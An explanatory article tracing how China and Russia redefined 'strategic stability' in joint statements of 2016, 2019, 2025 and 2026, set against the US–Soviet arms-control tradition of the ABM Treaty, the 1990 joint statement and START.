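# China–Russia joint statements on global strategic stability since 2016

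## What did "strategic stability" mean before 2016?

Since June 2016 the presidents of China and Russia have issued three joint statements devoted to "global strategic stability", in 2016, 2019 and 2025, and they returned to the subject in a long general statement in May 2026. In them the two governments set out what they think makes nuclear war or an arms race more likely. Much of what they object to is American policy: missile defence, long-range strike weapons, plans for weapons in space, and military alliances. American and Soviet officials had for decades used the term mainly for the question of whether either side would gain by attacking first with nuclear weapons or by racing to build more of them. In 2016 China and Russia widened it to cover the political conduct of states.

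### Striking first and striking back

The older meaning rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If a government keeps its missiles in submarines at sea or on trucks that keep moving, no attacker can expect to destroy them all, so its leaders have time to find out whether a warning of attack is real. A government whose missiles stand in known silos has less time. A counterforce attack, one aimed at weapons and command systems rather than cities, might leave it with little to retaliate with, so its leaders could conclude that they must launch early or lose the chance.

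*Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the US–Soviet arms talks of the 1980s, traces the idea of stability to *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by the economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They feared a war in which each side attacked because it believed the other was about to. They proposed making both sides' forces hard to destroy and leaving both countries open to retaliation, a condition later writers called mutual vulnerability. For them, stability also had to be "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations".

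Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability, or first-strike stability, exists when neither side in a confrontation has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. It was in doubt in October 1969, when the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert during a border crisis because he expected a Soviet nuclear attack. Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a reason to enlarge or improve its arsenal out of the same fear. It was missing in 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a major build-up of long-range forces, partly out of worry about the survival of Soviet missiles.

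Both examples come from Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), in which he argues that the two parts are one phenomenon at different speeds. A state that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, move them within months or build more over several years. Acton also distinguishes two terms that many writers treat as one. In his usage, first-strike stability depends only on technical factors such as silo hardness and missile accuracy, while crisis stability also depends on panic, bad advice and misread signals.

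Together the two parts form the narrow concept of strategic stability, which concerns nuclear forces and the incentives they create. Critics have long complained that states go to war for reasons other than the properties of their missiles. Acton grants that politics drives most conflicts, but he replies that the concept was only ever about one path to nuclear war, and that once relations have collapsed, for whatever reason, it matters a great deal whether either side feels pressure to strike first. That seems right, though it also means that two governments can have a stable relationship in this sense and still be thoroughly hostile to each other.

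Before 2016, "strategic stability" was used in at least three senses. Acton reports how they were distinguished by Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the talks on New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty limiting deployed strategic nuclear weapons. Warner's narrowest sense is close to the one above. A wider one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the widest is a regional or global order in which states live in peace and harmony.

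Alliance commitments were in tension with the narrow concept of strategic stability from the start. The United States had promised to defend its allies, and some of them, such as West Berlin, lay within reach of much larger Soviet-bloc armies. If an all-out nuclear war would destroy both superpowers, a threat to begin one over Berlin was hard to believe. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's thought, points out that in July 1961, the year his book with Halperin appeared, Schelling was advising President Kennedy to plan for using a few nuclear weapons over Berlin as a signal of resolve. The essay reasonably treats stability and this kind of signaling as conflicting aims.

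### Why limits on defence came with limits on offence

Missile defence can weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Suppose a country has 300 single-warhead missiles and its opponent has 100 interceptors, each able to stop one missile. If the country fires everything, 200 missiles get through. If the opponent strikes first and destroys all but 60, the same interceptors can in principle stop all 60. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may therefore still be able to stop the retaliation after a first strike. The obvious response for the country with 300 missiles is to build more.

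The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Its preamble said that limits on defence would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Each side gave up nationwide missile defence but could keep two sites with at most 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The parties also renounced interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and Article IX barred them from transferring ABM systems to other states or stationing them abroad.

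Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972 together with an Interim Agreement that capped the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. The limits on defences and on offensive arms depended on each other. When the US Department of State (1972) presented the agreements, it highlighted the American delegation's formal warning of 9 May that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive arms within five years. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, a Soviet scientific committee had concluded by October 1967 that a national missile defence was not feasible, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to stop the Americans from building one.

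The Interim Agreement limited launchers but left a large gap by not limiting the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, so a single missile could now threaten several silos. This hurt the Soviet Union more because it relied more on land-based missiles. By American estimates for 1980, these carried 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads but only 24 per cent of American ones. Half of the American warheads were on submarines.

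### The definition of June 1990

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence based partly in space, which he said would provide a more lasting stability than the threat of retaliation. Soviet leaders answered that such a shield would let the United States strike first and survive the retaliation. For several years they refused to cut offensive arms without new limits on space weapons, but they dropped this condition in September 1989. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) cut Soviet heavy missiles from 308 to 154 and put no new limits on missile defence.

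Scholars disagree about how far the two sides shared an idea of stability by then. Suslov (2020), in *S – Strategic Stability*, describes a common understanding that served as the conceptual basis for START I, while *Negotiating Primacy* describes two governments using the same words for opposed purposes. The bargaining record favours the second reading. The two conceptions differed on five main issues in 1985, and the Soviet side clearly prevailed on only one of them, the right to keep mobile land-based missiles.

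On 1 June 1990, with START I still under negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement announcing further talks "to ensure strategic stability, transparency and predictability" (*Soviet-United States Joint Statement*, George Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They would seek agreements that made nuclear forces more likely to survive an attack, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and establish "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses". In practice they meant to reduce the number of warheads per missile and to favour weapons that are hard to destroy. A silo-based missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two.

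This is the closest thing to an agreed US–Soviet definition, though Viktor Koltunov, a retired Russian general who had worked on arms treaties for the General Staff, denies that it is one. Anufriev (2024), in *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, put this objection to Alexey Arbatov, a Russian scholar who had advised the Soviet delegation at the START talks. Arbatov conceded that the document is convoluted and has no explicit definition, which he blamed on diplomatic compromise. He maintained that it still implies one, in which stability is a relationship without incentives for a first strike, and the measures on warheads, survivability and defence are ways to achieve it. His reading follows the text closely. Even if Koltunov is right, the document shows what the two governments thought they were negotiating about.

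The two governments were negotiating about weapons, and their statement doesn't mention alliances, interference in other countries' affairs or either party's political conduct. Other states come up only in the fifth and last point, where the two governments ask them to help reduce the risk of nuclear war, particularly by preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither government asked whether a third country's arsenal might upset the balance.

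*Negotiating Primacy* recounts that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, tried to go further a year later, at the Moscow summit of July 1991. He offered President George H. W. Bush "a new concept of strategic stability" that would include political and economic stability in Europe, joint approaches to India and China, and even water and population growth. Bush answered the points one by one but never took up the concept. Gorbachev had thus proposed a broad meaning 25 years before China and Russia adopted theirs, although he wanted it as a basis for partnership with Washington.

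### China, Russia and the end of the ABM Treaty

China was not party to any of these US–Soviet texts, but it had a stake in the ABM Treaty because limited missile defences are most effective against small arsenals like its own. By the late 1990s it was defending the treaty jointly with Russia. The two countries had already begun to issue joint declarations about world politics. Their 1997 *China-Russia Joint Statement on International Issues and Relations* rejected "hegemonism and power politics" and called non-interference a basic norm between states, but it did not present these positions as a theory of nuclear stability.

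The fullest early text on missile defence dates from 18 July 2000, when Jiang Zemin and Vladimir Putin met in Beijing. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 1 August 2000 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2000) contains an English version. The two presidents called the ABM Treaty "the cornerstone of global strategic stability", accused the United States of seeking "unilateral superiority" through its planned national missile defence, and predicted another round of the arms race if the treaty collapsed. These points fit the narrow concept of strategic stability, but the statement also covered broader political issues. Jiang and Putin asked for a "just and equitable international political order", warned that even shorter-range missile defences must not strengthen "exclusive military and political blocs", opposed such defences in the Asia-Pacific, and declared any inclusion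 of Taiwan in them unacceptable. They also looked forward to nuclear reductions by Russia and the United States that other nuclear powers would join "in due course".

Several of the complaints made from 2016 onward had therefore already appeared in writing by 2000. Jiang and Putin did not yet include them in the definition of strategic stability. They presented the political demands alongside it, as a better response to new dangers than scrapping the treaty.

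Russia also continued to discuss strategic stability with the United States. Six weeks before the Beijing meeting, Putin and President Bill Clinton called the ABM Treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability" and agreed that offensive and defensive arms could not be considered separately, according to the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000) in the Public Papers of the Presidents. They signed another statement on the subject on 21 July, three days after Putin signed his with Jiang. Diplomats interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Sino-Russo unity against US missile shield plans* doubted that China and Russia were fully united on missile defence. In July 2001 Jiang and Putin again backed the ABM Treaty when they signed a treaty of friendship, and The Independent reported that they stressed they were not forming a military pact.

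On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), Bush argued that the main threats now came from terrorists and "rogue states" and that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against their missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* lists Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the governments that received formal notice. The United States was not required to notify China.

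Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia, "unlike other nuclear powers" (a group that included China), could already penetrate missile defences. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II, a follow-on treaty to reduce offensive arms, at almost the same time. Bush (2002), in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said the United States could now work on missile defence with its allies, which the treaty had prohibited.

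The end of the treaty also removed its ban on interceptors in space. On 12 February 2008, China and Russia jointly submitted a draft treaty against placing weapons in orbit (the PPWT) to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for arms negotiations (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China and Russia jointly submitted the draft Treaty on PPWT*, 2008). The Russian Foreign Ministry (2008) traced the idea to a speech Putin gave in Munich a year earlier. The two governments submitted a revised draft in June 2014.

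By 2013 official usage had loosened, especially in Moscow. Acton wrote that year that the Russian government used "strategic stability" like "diplomatic spackling paste". Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov was refusing further nuclear cuts until the parties addressed every factor affecting stability. His list included missile defence, which fits the narrow concept, and imbalances in conventional armies, which fit it less well. American officials kept closer to the narrow sense and in 2010 began to apply the term to relations with China. Many Chinese scholars doubted that it could apply to that relationship, because they thought stability required balance and symmetry and China was far weaker than the United States. Chinese diplomats still called for "international strategic stability", but Acton could not tell exactly what they meant by it.

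## What did the 2016 statement say, and how did it redefine the term?

Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin signed the Joint Statement on Strengthening Global Strategic Stability in Beijing on 25 June 2016. It has about a dozen paragraphs, most of them complaints about weapons, and the new definition comes near the end. Two weeks later, Chinese and Russian diplomats in New York asked the UN to circulate it to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Russian text is in the United Nations' *Письмо представителей Китая и Российской Федерации при Организации Объединенных Наций* (2016), and the Chinese text is in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *中华人民共和国主席和俄罗斯联邦总统关于加强全球战略稳定的联合声明* (2016). The English quotations from the statement in what follows are translations of these two texts.

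### The complaints, in order

The presidents begin by saying that "certain states and military-political alliances" seek decisive superiority in arms and military technology, which they argue would let these states use or threaten force wherever it suited them. They accuse the same states of openly ignoring the basic principle that no state's security should be diminished, and of pursuing their own security at the expense of others. The result, they say, is an uncontrolled military build-up. The two foreign ministers used a related phrase, "equal and indivisible security", in a declaration on international law from the same day (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, 2016), meaning that no state should strengthen its security at another's expense.

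The presidents then accuse some countries and alliances of refusing to discuss limits on the weapons that give them a decisive advantage, and call this an "important" cause of the damage to strategic stability. (In the UN's French translation, *Lettre datée du 8 juillet 2016, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2016), it is "la cause principale", the main cause.) They don't name the weapons, but they probably meant the non-nuclear systems they discuss next, since the United States and Russia were already limiting deployed strategic nuclear weapons under New START.

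Two paragraphs of the statement cover missile defence. In the first, Xi and Putin object to the unilateral development and deployment around the world of strategic missile defences, which intercept long-range missiles aimed at a country's homeland. They say this upsets the strategic balance and undercuts diplomatic efforts against the spread of missiles. In the second, they object to two American systems: Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of a naval missile defence, in Europe, and Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), which intercepts shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight. The United States had deployed THAAD in the Asia-Pacific and was considering it for Northeast Asia. The presidents call the official reasons for these deployments contrived and say the deployments will seriously harm the strategic security of China and Russia. Neither system was designed to protect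 the American mainland, so the presidents have moved from strategic to regional defences without acknowledging the change. Their objection to regional systems may still be sound, but it needs a separate argument.

The two language versions differ a little here. The unilateral steps are "destructive" in Russian but only "unconstructive" in Chinese. In Russian the stated reasons have "little in common" with real missile threats, while in Chinese they have nothing to do with them. Differences this small may be accidents of drafting, so they are weak evidence that each government was blunter about the system that worried it more.

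In the statement's one sentence on long-range strike, the presidents warn that Prompt Global Strike and other long-range precision weapons "could" seriously undermine the strategic balance and set off a new arms race. Prompt Global Strike was an American programme for conventional weapons that could reach a target anywhere in the world in about an hour. The presidents are more cautious here than on missile defence, which they say is already doing harm.

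In the 2016 statement, China and Russia call for negotiations for a binding treaty on weapons in space, based on the draft they had revised in 2014 (the PPWT). They also promote a political pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. The pledge is weaker, since a government that had made it could still deploy such weapons once another country had done so.

The presidents then say that any arms control measures should respect the principles that the UN General Assembly adopted at its first special session on disarmament in 1978, and should be fair, balanced and good for every state's security. They also cite Islamic State's repeated use of chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria and call for a convention against chemical and biological terrorism, to be drafted at the Conference on Disarmament.

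Islamic State is the only adversary that Xi and Putin name in the statement. They identify three American weapons programmes but never mention the United States. They also leave out nuclear sharing (basing a nuclear power's weapons on an ally's territory, with the ally's forces trained to deliver them) and extended nuclear deterrence (a nuclear power's promise to protect its allies with its nuclear weapons). Shinji Yamaguchi (山口, 2025) notes these two omissions in *中ロ「戦略的安定に関する共同声明」について*, a comparison of the three statements for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. The 2016 statement contains no numerical limits, deadlines, obligations or inspection arrangements.

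Surprisingly for a document on strategic stability, the 2016 statement mentions nuclear weapons only once, when the presidents complain that people think of strategic stability only in terms of those weapons.

### The definition

That complaint introduces the new definition. The international community, the presidents say, habitually treats strategic stability as a "purely military" notion that belongs to the field of nuclear weapons, and this does not reflect how broad and many-sided strategic questions have become. They propose to see it as a state of international relations with two sets of features:

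- In politics, all states and groups of states strictly observe international law and the UN Charter's rules on force and coercive measures. They respect the legitimate interests of every state and people when they deal with international and regional problems. They stay out of the political life of other states.
- In military affairs, every state holds its forces to the minimum that its national security requires. States refrain from any build-up, and from creating or enlarging any military-political alliance, that others could perceive as a threat to their national security and that would force them to respond in order to restore a disturbed balance. They settle disagreements through constructive dialogue and build up mutual trust.

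The 2016 statement defines strategic stability broadly. Its definition is closest to the widest of the three senses that Edward Warner distinguished, an order in which states live in peace and harmony. It includes none of the measures in the 1990 US–Soviet statement, nor that statement's aim of removing incentives to strike first.

In the 2016 statement, Xi and Putin called the nuclear concept incomplete, which implies that the old meaning is part of the new one, but they did not explain where it fits. China Daily's *全球战略稳定(quánqiú zhànlüè wěndìng)* (2016), a short explainer for English-speaking readers, went further than they did and reported that the statement had called the concept "outdated". A reader could not learn from the statement's two lists alone that the term had anything to do with surviving a nuclear attack. Huanqiu's editorial *维护全球战略稳定,中国又干了件实事* (May 2025) fixed this omission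 by placing stability between nuclear powers at the core of the wider idea.

The definition also doesn't specify what counts as "interference", but two other texts from the same day suggest that the governments understood it broadly. In the declaration on international law, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two foreign ministers condemned attempts to change legitimate governments and treated some extraterritorial uses of national law as violations of non-intervention. In a statement about the internet, published by China Daily as *Joint statement between the presidents of China and Russia* (2016), Xi and Putin promised to resist interference through "information space" and the "disruption of social order". If all of this counts as interference, an American court case or a foreign news site could reduce global strategic stability under the definition, though the presidents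 don't draw that conclusion.

### Can anyone apply it?

Whether a planned deployment violates the military half of the definition depends partly on how other states could perceive it, so the judge is whichever state feels threatened. The deployment must also force that state to restore a disturbed balance. This second condition is less objective than it looks, because Xi and Putin don't say what the balance consists of, and the state that responds is also the one that claims it had no choice.

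According to the Reuters report *Russia Secures Energy Deals, Talks Security with China as Putin Visits* (Fortune, 2016), NATO described its build-up in eastern Europe, including missile defence, as a necessary response to Russia's intervention in Ukraine. Russia saw the build-up as the threat and its own deployments as the countermeasure. Both sides can cite the same clause because it sets no starting point for deciding who is responding to whom.

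At least one newspaper reversed the clause. In the South China Morning Post's *China's Xi Jinping and Russia's Vladimir Putin slam US missile shields*, the presidents ask states not to push others into "countermeasures such as military buildups, or establishing and expanding military-political alliances". In the Chinese and Russian texts, the build-ups and alliances are the provocation. The mistake is easy to make because a new missile brigade can be either a provocation or a response to one, depending on which side acts first.

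The rule about minimum forces has a different weakness. Inspectors can't determine how many missiles a country needs by counting the ones it has. The country in the earlier example had 60 of its 300 missiles left after a first strike and faced 100 interceptors. If the opponent could always destroy four-fifths of the missiles, the country would need more than 500 before any of the survivors got through. It could sincerely call 500 or so its minimum, and its opponent could just as sincerely call the 200 new missiles a threat. The country would then be following the first rule of the military half while breaking the second.

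According to Arbatov (2022), the 1990 concept of strategic stability was meant to replace "equality and equal security", a principle from the 1970s arms talks that he calls amorphous and subjective. That description also fits the 2016 wording. The 1990 criteria were rough, but they directed negotiators towards things they could count, such as warheads per missile.

The political half looks firmer because the UN Charter is binding law. But the Security Council has the main responsibility for enforcing the Charter's rules on force, and China, Russia and the United States each have a veto there. In their declaration on international law, the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers also insisted that every mechanism for settling disputes must be based on consent, so an accused government could decline to be judged.

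The definition restricts forming or enlarging alliances, so existing ones can apparently continue, including Russia's Collective Security Treaty Organization and China's defence treaty with North Korea. A new alliance would also be allowed if no outsider could see it as a threat, but it is hard to think of one worth having that would meet this condition. A defensive alliance deters an attacker by making heavy losses seem likely, and the state being deterred can nearly always describe the forces involved as a threat. If that state's perception decides whether the alliance is allowed, it can veto its neighbours' choice of allies.

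In the general statement they issued the same day, Xinhua's *中华人民共和国和俄罗斯联邦联合声明* (2016), China and Russia said that their relationship was not an alliance and was not directed against third countries. This let them avoid applying the test to themselves, but the test is based on what others perceive, so their own description can't settle it.

China and Russia could reply that the 2016 statement sets out principles for governments to act on and is not a draft treaty. The 1990 statement was also vague, since "an appropriate relationship" between offence and defence is not a measurable standard. Perception matters even in the narrow concept, so it makes sense to ask governments to consider how their deployments look to the other side. Politics also affects the danger. British and French missiles could devastate American cities, but Washington does not worry about them. Finally, China and Russia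 could argue that a concept confined to nuclear weapons overlooks conventional missiles and interceptors that can weaken a country's ability to retaliate.

Much of this is right, but the last point requires only a modest extension of the narrow concept, to cover any weapon that affects nuclear retaliation. American and Soviet negotiators had already taken account of missile defence in 1972. The point is no reason to add non-interference. The point about perception supports regular consultation, in which each side explains what it fears and why, and the presidents do ask for dialogue. But one side's fear doesn't prove that the other has done wrong.

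The broad concept also makes it harder to describe situations that the old term described well. When one term covers both political hostility and the temptation to launch first, it can't be used to show that one is high while the other is low. In 1972, for example, the superpowers were interfering in other countries' politics and leading rival alliances, so their relationship was unstable by the 2016 definition, yet they signed the ABM Treaty that year.

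### How commentators read it in 2016

Many early news reports focused more on the statement's complaints than on its definition of strategic stability. Reuters and the *South China Morning Post* described the statement as a set of appeals to other countries and did not mention that the presidents were redefining a term. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a summary carried by the *Kyiv Post*, presented the day's statements as criticism of Western actions for weakening strategic stability and infringing on Chinese and Russian interests.

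Chinese commentary didn't dispute that the United States was the target. Huanqiu's *It Wouldn't Be Wrong for the US To Take the Sino-Russian Statements* (2016), a translated commentary from the website of the nationalist *Global Times*, said the texts hardly mentioned the United States but fitted it very well. It described the phrase about strengthening global strategic stability as fairly new and said it would make people think of Washington as the largest source of strategic risk. Yue Gang, a retired Chinese colonel, focused more on China's rank, telling the South China Morning Post that China had once played a supporting role to the United States and was now joining Russia in a larger one.

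Anthony Rinna, an analyst of Russian policy in East Asia, published a less common interpretation of the statement in the East Asia Forum that July. He found the word "global" contradictory because the two countries' security interests were largely separate: Russia's standoff with NATO in eastern Europe was seldom an immediate concern for China, and Russia had to be cautious in the South China Sea. He concluded that the two governments' main shared worry was North Korea, and that they were warning it against further provocations while urging the United States not to act alone.

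The first half of this is persuasive, since the pairing of Aegis Ashore with THAAD does look like one complaint from each government. The second half is weaker. Putin did say that he and Xi had discussed the Korean nuclear issue (Li, 2016, *Joint boost pledged for world peace*, China Daily). But in the statement the presidents ask nothing of North Korea, and they dismiss the missile threat that the United States cited for THAAD as a pretext, so the statement seems unlikely to have been meant as a warning to Pyongyang.

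Other writers asked whether the two countries were moving towards an alliance. Duchâtel, in *China and Russia*, places the statement in a Chinese debate about a possible alliance treaty, under way since Xi and Putin attended each other's military parades in 2015. Huanqiu's commentator argued that neither government wanted an alliance, because it would disrupt the whole structure of world politics and both hoped to keep normal relations with the West. Zheng Yu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences likewise argued in China-US Focus that a looser partnership left each country room to pursue its own interests.

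Putin told reporters in Beijing that the two countries' views on international affairs were very close or almost identical. The Russian analyst Dmitri Trenin was more reserved about the summits in general. In *Russia-China Entente Must Move Past Rhetoric*, Trenin (2016) wrote that September that the two countries had come to understand the limits of their relationship as well as its potential, and now had to make sure that their leaders' agreements were carried out. The June statement gave officials little to carry out, because its concrete proposals, which were the space treaty, the pledge on space weapons and the convention on chemical and biological terrorism, all depended on other governments.

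## How did the statements change in 2019, 2025 and 2026?

Xi and Putin signed a second statement on global strategic stability on 5 June 2019, during Xi's state visit to Russia. They promised to act "in the spirit" of the 2016 statement and confirmed the importance of its principles, but left out its definition of strategic stability. The definition is also missing from the 2025 statement and from the passages on strategic stability in the 2026 one. The complaints against the United States became longer and more detailed, and part of the 2025 statement's argument again used the term in its older, nuclear sense.

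### 2019: a defence of treaties

In 2016 the presidents identified American weapons without naming the United States. They began the 2019 statement the same way, criticising an unnamed "certain state" for sabotaging arms control in pursuit of military advantage and "absolute security", their phrase for a state's attempt to make itself invulnerable at the expense of others. They then criticised the United States by name for leaving the ABM Treaty, planning missile defences in various regions and in space, withdrawing from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, imposing sanctions on Iran, undermining the ban on nuclear tests, and blocking a UN expert group's report on space weapons. The English text is in Ma and Polyanskiy's *Letter dated 7 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2019), with which Chinese and Russian diplomats sent the statement to the UN.

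Most of the 2019 statement is about treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Chinese and Russian presidents said the American withdrawal would make the nuclear field less predictable and lead to an arms race, and they asked the parties to settle their differences through dialogue. They didn't mention that the United States said it was leaving because Russia had deployed a missile the treaty prohibited.

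The presidents also worried about New START, which was due to expire in February 2021. They warned that if both it and the INF Treaty ended, the arrangements by which the two largest nuclear powers check on each other would face "total destruction" for the first time in decades. This argument relies on the narrow concept of strategic stability, although the presidents don't present it that way. A government that can inspect its opponent's forces knows roughly how many weapons it faces. Without inspections, its planners have to guess, and cautious planners guess high and ask for more missiles. The American and Soviet governments had similar reasons in 1990 for wanting "transparency and predictability" along with stability.

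China never belonged to the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or New START, so it could defend all three without limiting its own forces. In *Working Together to Maintain Global Strategic Stability and Promote World Peace*, an article for Russian news agencies, Chinese assistant foreign minister Zhang (2019) called this US–Russian treaty system an important part of global security. He reported that China and Russia wanted New START extended. The English text of their joint statement contains the warning about the treaty's prospects but no call to extend it.

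The test ban was more awkward for Beijing because China, like the United States, had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 but not ratified it. The treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it can't enter into force until every state on a specified list, including China and the United States, ratifies it. Xi and Putin criticised the United States for saying that it would not seek ratification and for preparing its test site for a possible return to testing. They promised to "make every effort" to bring the treaty into force. Russia had ratified it in 2000, but China still had to do so.

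The presidents also defended the 2015 agreement under which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. They called the American sanctions unacceptable, but asked Iran to stop moving away from its commitments. Nearly all the other demands in these statements are addressed to the United States or its allies.

The 2019 statement omitted much of the 2016 one. The presidents no longer mentioned Prompt Global Strike, Aegis Ashore or THAAD, and they said nothing about non-interference in other states' politics. Their objection to alliances had shrunk to a demand that nuclear powers end nuclear sharing and return their weapons to their own territory. In 2016 they had said that "strategic stability" should cover political conduct in general, but in 2019 they hardly used this wider meaning and wrote mainly about keeping arms treaties in force.

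### The general statements of 2022 to 2024

Between the second and third of these statements, the two governments issued several general ones about world affairs. The best known, *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022* (USC US-China Institute, 2022), came twenty days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In it, the two governments opposed further NATO enlargement and treated AUKUS, the partnership through which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, as a matter of strategic stability. They also expressed concern about American missile defences "combined with" precise non-nuclear weapons for "disarming strikes", an early version of the argument they set out at length in 2025.

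Two more general statements followed, in March 2023 and May 2024. Diplomats submitted the first to the UN under nine agenda items, from macroeconomic policy to Palestine and outer space (United Nations' *Letter dated 28 March 2023* (2023)). The second marked 75 years of diplomatic relations (United Nations' *Letter dated 4 June 2024 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (2024)). In *A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) takes the statements of these years as evidence that relations intensified after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but also finds discrepancies that point to contentious issues between the two countries.

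### 2025: strike first, then intercept

China and Russia issued their third statement on strategic stability on 8 May 2025, when Xi was in Moscow for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War in Europe. It has 25 paragraphs, about twice as many as the first. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version as *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). The two governments also had the statement circulated at the International Atomic Energy Agency, in the agency's *Communication from the Permanent Missions of the Russian Federation* (2025).

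In the 2025 statement, the two governments say that the risk of nuclear conflict has increased. The first cause they give is that some nuclear-weapon states are expanding old and new alliances "close to the frontiers" of other nuclear-weapon states to gain permanent footholds there. In 2016 the presidents had made a broader request, asking all states not to form or enlarge alliances that others could perceive as a threat.

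The 2025 statement's discussion of weapons is much more carefully argued than those in its predecessors. In its account, alliances provide bases that can hold missiles with short flight times, which could destroy command posts and missile launchers before their owner has time to react. Non-nuclear allies are also buying long-range missiles of their own. Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme announced that year, would then intercept the missiles that survived the first attack. The two governments combine these points into a single scenario, in which an attacker carries out "in fact a first strike" and expects its defences to repel "a radically weakened retaliatory strike".

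This is the problem of the country with 300 missiles, of which 60 survive an attack to face 100 interceptors. In the 2016 statement, the presidents raised several parts of this problem, including missile defence and long-range precision weapons, but listed them as separate complaints. *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025), an article for the Arms Control Association, likewise found the new text far longer and more specific on missile defence than the brief objections of earlier years.

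The governments are less careful in their claims about intention. They first say that the owners of these weapons either openly assign them to a first strike or could use them for one. These are different charges, since a weapon can be suitable for a first strike without anyone planning one. In the next paragraph, they say the whole set of policies is "obviously aimed at" weakening other states' deterrent forces, but the only evidence they offer is a general reference to doctrine.

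They also accuse the United States of completely rejecting the "inseparable interrelationship" between strategic offensive and defensive arms, which they call "one of the central and fundamental principles" of global strategic stability. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 were based on this principle, but the 2016 definition doesn't include it. In 2016 China and Russia complained that people think of strategic stability only in terms of nuclear weapons, but in 2025 they based their main accusation against Golden Dome on the central idea of nuclear arms control.

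They apply only half of this reasoning, however. If defences drive an opponent to build more missiles, more missiles also give the other side a reason to build defences, and in 1972 the superpowers limited both. In 2025 neither China nor Russia offers to limit its own offensive forces. Yamaguchi, comparing the first three statements, argues that China's large nuclear build-up is itself destabilising and that China has not explained it. He also thinks it unfair to blame worsening relations between the great powers on American policy alone, given Russia's annexation of Crimea and invasion of Ukraine and China's conduct at sea.

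One change in the complaint about missile defence followed a change in American policy. Yamaguchi points out that the main worry in 2016 was that defences against countries such as North Korea might also affect China and Russia. By 2025 the two governments could quote American language about "peer and near-peer adversaries", so they no longer had to argue that the stated purpose of the defences was a pretext.

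The presidents had named the United States repeatedly in 2019, but the governments now mostly referred to it indirectly, writing of "some" or "individual" nuclear-weapon states. They named it only in the title of the "Golden (Iron) Dome for America" programme, in a gloss on the membership of AUKUS, and in a demand that the United States and its allies stop military biological activities. The indirect references are still fairly clear, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states and two of them wrote the statement.

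### 2026: the same positions in a longer document

The May 2026 text is broader than the earlier statements, and most of it concerns matters other than strategic stability, including trade, railways and border bridges. Xi and Putin signed it in Beijing on 20 May as a "joint statement on further strengthening comprehensive strategic coordination", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping and Russian President Vladimir Putin Meet the Press* (2026). Bogusz and Rodkiewicz (2026), in *No change in course*, count it as one of two politically significant documents from a summit that also produced 42 sectoral and business agreements.

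The fullest English version is a machine translation of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text, published in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*. The translation is rough, rendering AUKUS as "Okus" and a peer adversary as an "even-handed" one. Its substance is clear enough, but no argument should depend on its exact wording. Faulconbridge (2026), reporting for Reuters, provides an independent check on one important sentence, in which the two governments condemn pre-emptive missile strikes meant to "decapitate and disarm the enemy".

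The presidents begin the passages on strategic stability by saying that the positions of May 2025 "remain relevant". They repeat the objections to missiles based abroad, to Golden Dome and to weapons in space, and they again call the link between offensive and defensive weapons a core principle. They again treat pre-emptive strikes and missile defence as separate complaints, in neighbouring paragraphs, and don't repeat the scenario in which a first strike is followed by the interception of a weakened retaliation.

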